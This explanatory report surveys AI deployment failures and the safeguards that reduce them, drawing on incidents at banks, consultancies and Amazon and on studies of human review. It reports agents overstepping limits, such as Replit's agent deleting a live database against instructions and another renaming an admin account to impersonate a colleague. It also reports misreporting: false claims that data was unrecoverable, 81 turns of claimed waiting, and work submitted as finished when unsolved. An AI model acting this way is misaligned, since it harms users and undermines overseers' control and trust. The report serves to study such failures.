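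Commonwealth Bank of Australia also misjudged how many people it would need. In July 2025, it announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot to handle telephone queries. According to Lee, a reporter for The Nightly, the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. But the Finance Sector Union's *WIN*, an announcement to its members, describes rising call volumes, overtime, and team leaders answering telephones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission.

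The bank reversed the cuts in August. It confirmed to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that it had been wrong to say it no longer needed the jobs. In a statement quoted in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, the bank said it "should have been more thorough" and had apologised. The 45 employees could stay or accept a payment to leave. According to the union, managers admitted they had not properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months.

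Both sides' figures could be correct. The bot may have taken 2,000 calls a week while the total number of calls rose by more than that. But even the bank's figure seems too small to justify the cuts. Shared among 45 people, 2,000 calls a week is about nine calls each per working day. At ten minutes a call, they would occupy about nine full-time employees. The bank may have expected further savings. Nothing it published suggests that the bot malfunctioned.

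### Agents with access to live systems

Replit sells a coding platform with an agent that builds software from instructions in ordinary language. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was using it to build an application. He had told the agent not to make any more changes without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then reported that he could not restore the data, but Lemkin recovered it with the platform's rollback function.

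The main losses were therefore time and trust. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, called the deletion unacceptable and offered a refund. He said Replit would automatically separate development databases from those used by customers, and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. The agent had failed to follow a clear instruction, which is a model error. But that instruction was the only safeguard for the live data, so the data was safe only if the model followed it every time.

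Similar accidents continued after Replit's changes. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that in April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted a company's database in nine seconds. The article mistakenly says Anthropic operates Cursor, so it is a weak source for the details, and the counts below exclude this case.

The cause of an outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, is in dispute. Four people told the Financial Times that an AWS system was down for 13 hours in December 2025 after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The agent had decided to delete and recreate part of the system, according to The Decoder's summary of the report. The newspaper also linked a second outage to Amazon's AI tools. GeekWire noted that many outlets repeated the story as an example of the risks of agents.

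Amazon replied that the cause was "user error" in setting up the access controls. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the problem. Amazon called the report of a second outage at AWS entirely false. It then required a second person's review for access to live systems.

The two accounts of the December outage are compatible. Wrong access settings would explain how Kiro could delete something important, and the newspaper's sources describe what it did with that access. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have caused the same damage. But in its statement, Amazon does not address whether an engineer would have chosen to delete the system, so it is unclear how much the agent's judgement contributed.

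In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that one of them stopped shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. An internal document prepared for a review meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Somebody removed that line before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions.

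Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon did not say which incident this was, so it may not have been the six-hour outage. Pan and colleagues describe the same kind of fault in their example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an old procedure. The tool may have reported the wiki's contents accurately, but neither the tool nor the engineer detected that the page was out of date.

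Amazon also said that the cause of this incident was "unrelated to AI", because its systems had allowed one person's mistake to spread too far. That reasonably explains why the damage was so wide, but the mistake itself began with the tool's advice. Amazon and the press also disagree about what changed afterwards. CNBC obtained a note in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established and promised "controlled friction" for the most important changes. Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI.

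A case from October 2026 shows why early reports should be read with care. The Swedish broadcaster TV4 lost the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge Sverige* shortly before it was due to air. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted it, according to Tom's Hardware (*Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*). After investigating, TV4 denied this and blamed human error and a failed backup (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*).

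The raw footage survived, but editors have to cut the whole season again, and Prada (2026) reports in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* that the premiere has been delayed to 2027. TV4 has better access to the evidence than the newspaper's anonymous sources, but it also has a reputation to protect. The counts below exclude this case too. A working backup would have saved most of the lost work, whoever or whatever deleted the files.

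### False references in paid reports

In 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm gave the federal employment department a report on a computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department paid about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October 2025, Deloitte supplied a corrected version that disclosed the use of GPT-4o and agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

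The false references are harmful even if that is true. A reader uses references to check whether the evidence supports a recommendation. If some of the sources do not exist, the reader has to check all the rest, which is the work the client had paid Deloitte to do.

Deloitte soon faced a similar complaint in Canada. Its C$1.6 million report for a provincial government on the shortage of nurses and doctors cited several studies that did not exist and attributed them to real researchers, according to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025). The Independent, a news site in Newfoundland and Labrador, had investigated the report. In August 2026, *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI* (Brake, 2026) added that Deloitte had helped write the government's response to that investigation.

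Two more disputes about Deloitte's work became public in the second half of 2026. *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 25 October that Western Australia is seeking a refund for a report on universities that Deloitte prepared with the help of AI. Deloitte's report had false references and wrong sums. This was about a year after the Australian federal refund, so the earlier publicity did not prevent a repeat.

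In Wellington, New Zealand, Mayor Andrew Little said that AI had written "large chunks" of a NZ$435,000 Deloitte report on the city council's staffing. *Wellington Council's $435K Deloitte Report Had AI Writing* (Cross, 2026) lists errors including staff counted twice and expenses overstated by $21.5 million. Deloitte warned in the small print that the report's assumptions needed checking and that nobody should rely on it for decisions. Deloitte had not offered a refund by early September, whereas the Australian dispute had ended with a partial one. The evidence that AI caused the errors is weaker here than in the other Deloitte cases, because people can also count staff twice without using AI.

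KPMG has had the same problem as Deloitte. In June 2026, it withdrew a report about AI agents after the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others said that the report's claims about how they used AI were untrue. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, concluded that a model had invented the claims, according to *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026). *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases of AI errors that embarrassed governments.

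False references are probably overrepresented among known errors because they are easy to find. Anyone can search for a study's title and discover that it does not exist. Finding a wrong sum usually takes the original data, and finding a weak argument takes an expert. Reports with correct references could therefore contain other, unnoticed model errors.

Small organisations can lose money through one unchecked detail. In 2026, Inland Fireworks, a company in New South Wales, asked ChatGPT how to challenge a safety regulator's seizure of A$80,000 worth of fireworks. Bureau of AI's *ChatGPT gave Inland Fireworks a wrong email address* reports that the company sent its application one day before the deadline, to an address ChatGPT supplied that did not exist. The company could have checked the address on the commission's website in a minute. A commissioner refused to accept the application late,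 and the company now has to pay to have the fireworks destroyed, at an estimated cost of more than A$100,000. It might have lost the case anyway, so the wrong address may not have caused the whole loss.

### Two deployments that held up

One of the best-measured successful deployments used a much older model than most of these failures did. In a study published in 2025, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond examined 5,172 customer-support workers at a business software company. The company had given some of them an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-3. It read each customer chat and suggested replies and links to technical documents. The worker could send, edit or ignore each suggestion.

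The company introduced the assistant gradually, so the economists could compare workers who had it with those who did not yet have it. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Less experienced workers improved in both speed and quality. The most experienced became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little, perhaps because they sometimes accepted suggestions worse than their own answers. The study measured actual work instead of asking people how productive they felt, although it was not a randomised trial.

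The second deployment is at Trane Technologies, which makes heating and cooling equipment. Its agent answers technicians' questions using live data from the machines. Lorica (2026), in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, reports that in Trane's internal benchmark the agent cut the time for a diagnostic task to about 20 seconds, down from 20 minutes. This is weaker evidence, because the company ran the test itself and the figure measures speed. Lorica gives no figure for how often the diagnoses were right. A wrong diagnosis could lead a technician to replace the wrong part and lose far more than the 20 minutes saved.

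Scope, checking and permissions all differed from those in the failures:

| | Software company's assistant | Trane's agent | New York City's chatbot | Replit's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Support for one company's products | Faults in heating and cooling equipment | City rules and, later, city services in general | Any software the user asks for |
| Who checks the output | A support worker, before the customer sees it | The technician who asked | The member of the public who asked | The user, often after the agent has acted |
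| What it can do alone | Suggest text | Look up data and answer | Answer the public | Change code and, in July 2025, live data |

What the checker knows matters as much as whether there is a check. A support worker who knows the product can recognise a bad suggestion, and a technician can compare a diagnosis with the machine. But a shop owner who asks a city chatbot whether it is legal to refuse cash does not know the answer, and so may not recognise a wrong one. Bean and colleagues found the same difficulty when members of the public asked chatbots about medical symptoms.

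Other companies that Lorica describes set similar limits. At the electricity company Duke Energy, agents run the simulations used to plan the grid, but engineers check the results and decide what to do. DBS Bank links 70 to 80 agents in a chain to help draft credit memos, and its staff remain responsible for the final analysis. If each of 75 agents had an independent 99% chance of doing its part correctly, and any error spoiled the memo, only 47% of memos would be correct. Some errors will not matter to the final memo, but this shows why the bank would want a person to read it.

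Giving an assistant good information also takes preparation. HEMA, a Dutch retailer, built its assistant on a catalogue of its teams and computer systems that it had maintained for years. Tottenham Hotspur, an English football club, spent about two years combining its customer records before it launched an agent to help supporters. Similar work would have reduced the risk of an assistant giving advice from an outdated wiki.

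Tight limits also have a drawback. Nick Ung of the taxi-app company Lyft told Lorica that agents following a detailed script cannot handle situations its writers did not foresee. Lyft sends sensitive matters such as fraud and safety to people, but does not prescribe every step the agent takes on other requests. Lorica warns that most of the published results come from the companies themselves or their suppliers, so these examples are better evidence of how firms design such systems than of how well the systems work.

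### Where the failures arose

The table groups the 13 cases by where each one mainly went wrong. Some fit more than one group. New York's chatbot, for instance, misstated the law and also lacked information it should have had.

| Where the failure arose | Cases | Error by the tool | Choice by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or outdated information | Amazon's retail site | Wrong advice | An engineer acted on it, and systems let the mistake spread |
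| Policy misapplied | Air Canada, New York City | Wrong refund rule, wrong legal advice | Both left the public to check the answers |
| Excessive permissions | Replit, AWS | Deletion against instructions at Replit, disputed at AWS | Agents could delete live systems |
| Poor handover to a person | Klarna | No specific error published | Cost had priority over quality |
| Unchecked output | Four Deloitte reports, KPMG, Inland Fireworks | False references, claims, sums or contact details | Nobody checked before publishing or sending |
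| Wrong forecast of demand | Commonwealth Bank | None reported | The bank announced job cuts while calls were rising |

The tool made an error in ten cases, and a language model's role is reasonably clear in six of them. Of the other four, Air Canada's chatbot may not have used a language model, and the evidence that a model caused the errors is incomplete for KPMG and for Deloitte's reports in Wellington and Canada. The published evidence suggests that the cases at Klarna and Commonwealth Bank were design choices rather than errors by the tool, as was the AWS outage if Amazon's account is complete.

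People made a choice that contributed to the harm in all 13 cases, which is unsurprising for two reasons. First, after an accident, an investigator can nearly always name a check that would have prevented it. Second, cases become public mostly when checks were missing or failed. If a Deloitte manager deletes a false reference before the client sees the report, there is no refund and no news story. Public cases therefore can't show how often checks work.

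The groups are still useful because they suggest different remedies. A more accurate model would probably invent fewer references and misstate fewer rules. It would not have corrected Commonwealth Bank's staffing forecast, and it could still have followed an outdated wiki page with no indication of its age. A better model might be less likely to delete a database, but making the agent unable to delete it prevents that mistake with any model.

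Newer models have not ended these failures. Deloitte's federal report in Australia used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and false references were still causing disputes in October 2026. Nobody has published which model produced the later false references, so they may also have come from older models. The cases can't show whether such errors have become rarer per report, because many more people now use AI to write reports.

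### Why incident reports give no failure rate

Calculating a failure rate requires the number of failures and the number of uses, and incident reports supply only some of the failures. Neither Deloitte nor KPMG, for example, has published how many of its reports used AI. The five bad consultancy reports would be 1% of the total if the two firms used AI in 500 reports during the period, but 0.01% if they used it in 50,000.

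Deloitte is one of the world's largest consultancies, so it writes more reports than most, and the first scandal gave journalists and academics a reason to examine its work closely. Four disputes about the firm therefore do not show that it is more careless than its competitors.

Larger collections of incidents have the same limitation. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* describes 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security software, so it benefits when companies worry about such damage. Even if every case is accurate, 188 failures could come from a few hundred thousand agent tasks or from many billions. A higher count next year could mean that agents had become less reliable, that more companies were using them, or that more people were reporting accidents.

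The count of known failures is also incomplete. Moffatt spent 15 months pursuing a claim that won C$650.88 in damages. Other passengers who received the same answer may have accepted the airline's refusal, or never learned that the answer was wrong. Companies can settle complaints privately, and an employee who repairs an agent's mistake may not tell anyone.

New York City's chatbot is an exception. The city knew how many questions people had asked, so the auditors could calculate an accuracy rate instead of just collecting bad answers. But the rate depended on the technology office's own judgement of which answers were correct. The office's reports for August 2025 recorded no inconsistent answers, although the auditors found some by asking the same question twice.

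## Which safeguards make a tool more dependable

The most dependable safeguards are limits that ordinary code enforces, because they hold whatever the model does. Checking a tool's output can also remove most errors, but every checker, whether a program, another model or a person, misses some mistakes and rejects some good work. Most teams with deployed agents already combine several of these measures.

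### Limits that code enforces

A company can narrow a task so that the agent meets fewer situations it handles badly. The shop could let its agent decide refunds of up to $100 on single-item orders and send the rest to staff. The company can also move some steps from the model to ordinary code. Once the agent has identified the order, code can check the date against the returns policy, calculate the refund and refuse anything over the limit. Code applies its rules the same way every time, including any that are wrong.

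Safeguards against repeated actions matter most for payments. If a shop's software crashes after the bank has paid a refund but before the software has recorded it, the agent may pay again when it restarts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes giving each action an identifier before sending it and reusing that identifier on any retry, so that the receiving system can recognise the repeat. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an identifier based on the wording of the request may not match, because a language model writes the request from scratch each time. The shop's code should build the identifier from the order number instead.

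Restricting an agent's permissions limits the damage when it goes wrong. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Without administrator rights it could not have renamed the account, but it might still have failed to find Turner. Pan and colleagues recommend describing an agent's job as carefully as a junior operator's while giving it no more authority than untrusted software.

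When an agent must change something, the company can make the change reversible, for example by holding refunds for an hour or moving deleted files to a bin. This works only if the agent can't also empty the bin. Jarmak describes a database incident in which the agent had access to both the live data and the backups, and notes that a warning in the prompt does not reduce what an agent can do.

Returning the agent itself to an earlier state is less useful. Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and judged that this would have been enough to fix 35 of them. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated it after being returned to the earlier state.

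### A checker and three attempts

Suppose 70% of an agent's results are correct, and a checker accepts 95% of the correct results and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 results, the checker accepts 665 correct ones and 30 wrong ones, so 4.3% of the accepted results are wrong, compared with 30% without the checker. It rejects the other 305, including 35 correct ones.

The company can have the agent try up to three times, stopping when the checker accepts a result. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the checker rejects all three is 0.305³, or 2.8%, so the accepted share rises to about 97%. The error share among accepted results stays at 4.3%, because each new attempt has the same chances of being right and of passing as the first. But because the company accepts more results, the number of wrong ones rises from 30 to 42.

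Retries work much less well when the agent's errors are correlated. Suppose the agent always succeeds on 70% of the tasks and always fails on the rest, while the checker's mistakes still vary from one attempt to the next. After the first round, 270 of the 305 rejected tasks are ones the agent can't do. Retrying those only gives the checker more chances to accept a bad result. In the second round, 45% of the results it accepts are wrong, and in the third round 94% are.

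| Arrangement, for 1,000 tasks | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Left for staff | Agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 0 | 1,000 |
| Checker, one attempt | 695 | 30 (4.3%) | 305 | 1,000 |
| Checker, up to three independent attempts | 972 | 42 (4.3%) | 28 | 1,398 |
| Checker, up to three attempts, agent always fails the same tasks | 781 | 81 (10.4%) | 219 | 1,550 |

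The checker's mistakes can also be correlated with the agent's. If both misread the returns policy in the same way, the checker might pass half of the bad results instead of a tenth, and 18% of the accepted results would be wrong after a single attempt. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate failure rates underestimates how often they all fail at once.

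A stricter checker improves accuracy more than extra attempts do. If the checker passed only 1% of bad results, the share of accepted results that are wrong would fall from 4.3% to under 0.5%. Adding a second checker with the original rates and independent mistakes would reduce errors about as much, but the two checkers together would reject 68 good results instead of 35.

Voting runs the agent several times and takes the majority answer, without using a checker. If an agent has a 70% chance of success on a task, the majority will be right 78% of the time with three independent runs and 84% of the time with five. If its chance is 40%, a vote of three lowers that to 35%. Voting doesn't help an agent that makes the same mistake every time, and it only works when answers can be compared, as refund amounts can.

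### Evidence that agents leave unused

An agent's own report that it has finished is a poor check. Jarmak describes 1,750 runs on 50 tasks in which one of four models submitted work every time but solved only 44% of the tasks, as measured by an external test.

A better check could often catch errors using information already in the run's record. In 68 of Wang and colleagues' 95 failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run ended, but in 60 of those 68, no agent acted on it. One agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms it had found as verified. Even when an agent or a tool flagged a problem, the response usually changed the next action without correcting the mistaken assumption behind it, and no response fully removed the error.

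Wang and colleagues also used Anthropic's model Claude to judge, from the records of each failed run, which safeguards could have caught the failure. A separate judge that reads the unused evidence could have caught it in 74% of the runs, a fixed statement of the task and its limits in 67%, checking beliefs against the actual files or websites in 43%, human review in 33% and automatic tests in 21%. The study did not test these safeguards in trials, and nobody has yet checked a sample of Claude's judgements by hand. It also covers only failed runs, so it can't show how much good work the separate judge would have rejected.

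### What made computer-use agents more repeatable

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did test their measures on computer-use agents. The table shows their results for retries and refined plans alongside the earlier figures for original and clearer instructions. Each figure is the share of tasks the agent completed in all three runs.

| Measure | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
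| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Up to five retries, told only that it had failed | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Up to five retries, told what went wrong | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |
| Clearer instructions, plus a plan refined twice from earlier runs | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

Retries with an explanation helped all three models more than retries without one. For GPT-5 and Claude, a single attempt with clearer instructions did slightly better than up to five retries without an explanation. Clearer instructions are a cheap improvement for a company that can say exactly what a finished job looks like.

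Plans drawn from earlier runs helped GPT-5 and Kimi, but Claude did slightly worse with them than with clear instructions alone. The researchers suspect that Claude often does tasks by writing code, and that their feedback software missed the changes this code made. Three smaller models also followed a fixed plan written before the first run, with the randomness in their word choice removed. Compared with their ordinary settings, one improved from 12.5% to 18.8%, while the other two hardly changed. A fixed plan therefore cannot replace fixed code, because the model still has to carry out each step.

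The retry results are probably better than a company would get. The simulated user had access to the benchmark's grader, so it could identify failed runs with certainty. A real checker would sometimes accept a failure or send back finished work.

### Knowing when to stop

An agent can also avoid errors by declining a task or stopping partway through. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 97 tasks in industrial data analysis, where some results are valid only if an earlier check succeeds. For example, if a measuring instrument is too inconsistent, an analysis of the differences it recorded is worthless, and the agent should stop or get better data. The benchmark pairs each decision to stop or change course with the same decision on sound data, where the agent should continue, so an agent that always stopped would also do badly.

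Across 13 models, agents were right on 92% of the paired decisions to continue but only 19% of the decisions to stop or change course. In 174 cases, an agent correctly reported that a check had failed and then ran the analysis that the failure ruled out.

The scoring was strict because it counted running such an analysis as an error even if the agent ignored the result in its report. Experts therefore reviewed a sample of reports from 11 of the models. They estimated that the reports relied on invalid evidence at 47% of the points where the agent should have stopped or changed course (interval 31% to 61%). This estimate is a better guide to the harm a reader might suffer, and it is still very high.

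Telling agents that a justified stop would count as finishing the job had uneven effects. GPT-6 Astra's correct stops rose from 23% to 79%, but its correct decisions to continue fell from 82% to 67%. The benchmark has 52 decisions where the agent should stop and 248 where it should continue, so Astra gained about 29 correct stops and lost about 37 correct continuations. The trade is worthwhile only if wrongly continuing does at least 1.3 times as much harm as wrongly stopping. Claude Fable 5.1's correct stops rose from 17% to 44% with no loss of correct continuations, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's correct stops did not change.

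In a follow-up on 32 tasks, Peng and colleagues gave the models the rules for valid analysis without mentioning that they could stop. This raised DeepSeek's correct stops by 25 percentage points, to 44%, and barely affected its other decisions. The same wording reduced Astra's correct decisions to continue by 42 points. A company has to test such an instruction on the model it uses, with both tasks that should go ahead and tasks that should not.

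Agents did much better on a small set of genetics tasks with a detailed protocol, where three OpenAI models stopped correctly in 62 of 72 cases. The subject and the access rules also differed, so the protocol may not fully explain the better results.

Restricting access through code was more dependable than any of these instructions. The benchmark's software withheld some data until the agent declared the result of the necessary check, and it recorded no unauthorised access in any reported run. The agents' mistakes mostly involved data they already had. A company can do the same by blocking the agent from the payment system until the identity check has passed.

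### How often reviewers miss mistakes

Human approval helps only to the extent that reviewers are likely to notice problems. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic programming skills each supervised a coding agent on six short tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants knew these checks covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, run it and question the agent.

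Reviewers found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden faults, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished work at 4 or 5 out of 5. Reviewers' confidence is therefore a poor way to decide which work needs a second look.

Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference to the share fixed. Participants fixed 28% of the faults in the first half and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had performed.

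A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a correct task since the failure. The samples are small, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty.

Experts can miss errors too. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The system was simulated and wrong unusually often, so these results show how strongly bad advice can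 influence experts, not how often radiologists make such mistakes at work.

Reviewers are much better at catching errors when they already know what the result should be. According to *For the record*, a review of software that writes medical notes, human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who has just seen the patient can compare the draft with what happened. Missing information is still hard to spot because nothing on the page looks wrong.

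How a tool presents its work also affects how easily people find its errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people missed small but important errors when they read a long list of an agent's steps. A new display helped them find errors faster. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) warns that most of this evidence comes from controlled studies of artificial tasks. Reviewers who will be held responsible for mistakes may check more carefully than study participants.

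### A second opinion for clinicians in Kenya

A tool can also be used to check a person's work. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI to test AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes and decisions during a visit. A green signal means no concern, and a yellow one offers advice. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must read it before continuing but can then ignore it.

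*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of the clinicians at each clinic. A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing who had used the tool. The main results come from the seven weeks after a one-month introductory period.

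| Type of error | Reduction in the introductory month | Reduction in the main period |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The first month's reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. Clinicians with the tool left almost as many red alerts unresolved as it would have raised for colleagues working without it. Penda then had respected colleagues at each clinic coach the others, and managers showed clinicians how their record on red alerts compared with their peers'. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%, but stayed at about 40% in the comparison group. Penda had also made the tool faster, so coaching may not explain the whole improvement.

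Many errors remained with the tool. The published reductions imply that the doctors found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without it and 49% with it. They also found treatment errors in a third of the visits that ended with a green signal. The doctors often disagreed about what counted as an error. They judged written records, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI paid for the study and helped to analyse it.

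*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of patient outcomes, which enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 Penda clinicians between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

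Expert reviews in the trial confirmed that the tool improved clinicians' notes, diagnoses and treatment plans. Better plans may have had little effect on the main result because about 98% of patients avoided treatment failure anyway. The trial also began four days after the first study ended, so some clinicians in the comparison group may already have learned from the tool.

Clinicians often made poor use of the alerts. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of the advice mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the experts thought their choice was justified only 28% of the time. Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives to use the tool, and it is unclear whether active management would have changed patients' results.

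Individual patients may still have benefited. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer who credits the tool with helping her identify an infant's heart defect. A trial of this size could easily miss important but rare benefits.

### Delay, staff time and refused work

AI Consult's model cost about four US cents a patient, and the median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without the tool. To keep it fast, Penda passed over slower models that might have given better advice on difficult cases. Penda also relaxed the rules for red alerts after early versions flagged incomplete histories too often, since clinicians who see too many alerts begin to ignore them.

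Staff time is usually the larger cost. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Part of the difference was repair time. Even so, a manager who gives reviewers five minutes per task should not expect them to find many such faults.

The main choice for the shop's agent is between refusing work and accepting errors. Suppose staff take ten minutes to decide each refund that the checker rejects, and always decide correctly. If the agent gets one attempt per request, the 305 rejected requests take staff 51 hours. Allowing three independent attempts saves 46 of those hours and adds 12 wrong refunds, so it is worthwhile if a wrong refund costs the shop less than about four hours of staff wages. If the agent always fails on the same requests, three attempts save only 14 hours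 and add 51 wrong refunds, so they are worthwhile only if each wrong refund costs less than 17 minutes of wages.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) applies similar reasoning to an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, that checked drafts against companies' financial statements. The reviewer caught 32% of the planted errors when it could look up one line, 48% with three lines and 100% with nine. The researchers counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. Nine lookups take 27 minutes, so they are worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. When the reviewer was given the error rate, it nearly always made either nine lookups or none, switching from none to nine at an error rate somewhere between 2% and 5%.

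At those prices, a more accurate tool can lead to more errors reaching the reader. If 5% of drafts are wrong, checking every draft pays for itself and catches all the errors. If the tool improves until only 2% are wrong, checking costs more than it saves, so the drafts go unchecked and all of those errors reach the reader.
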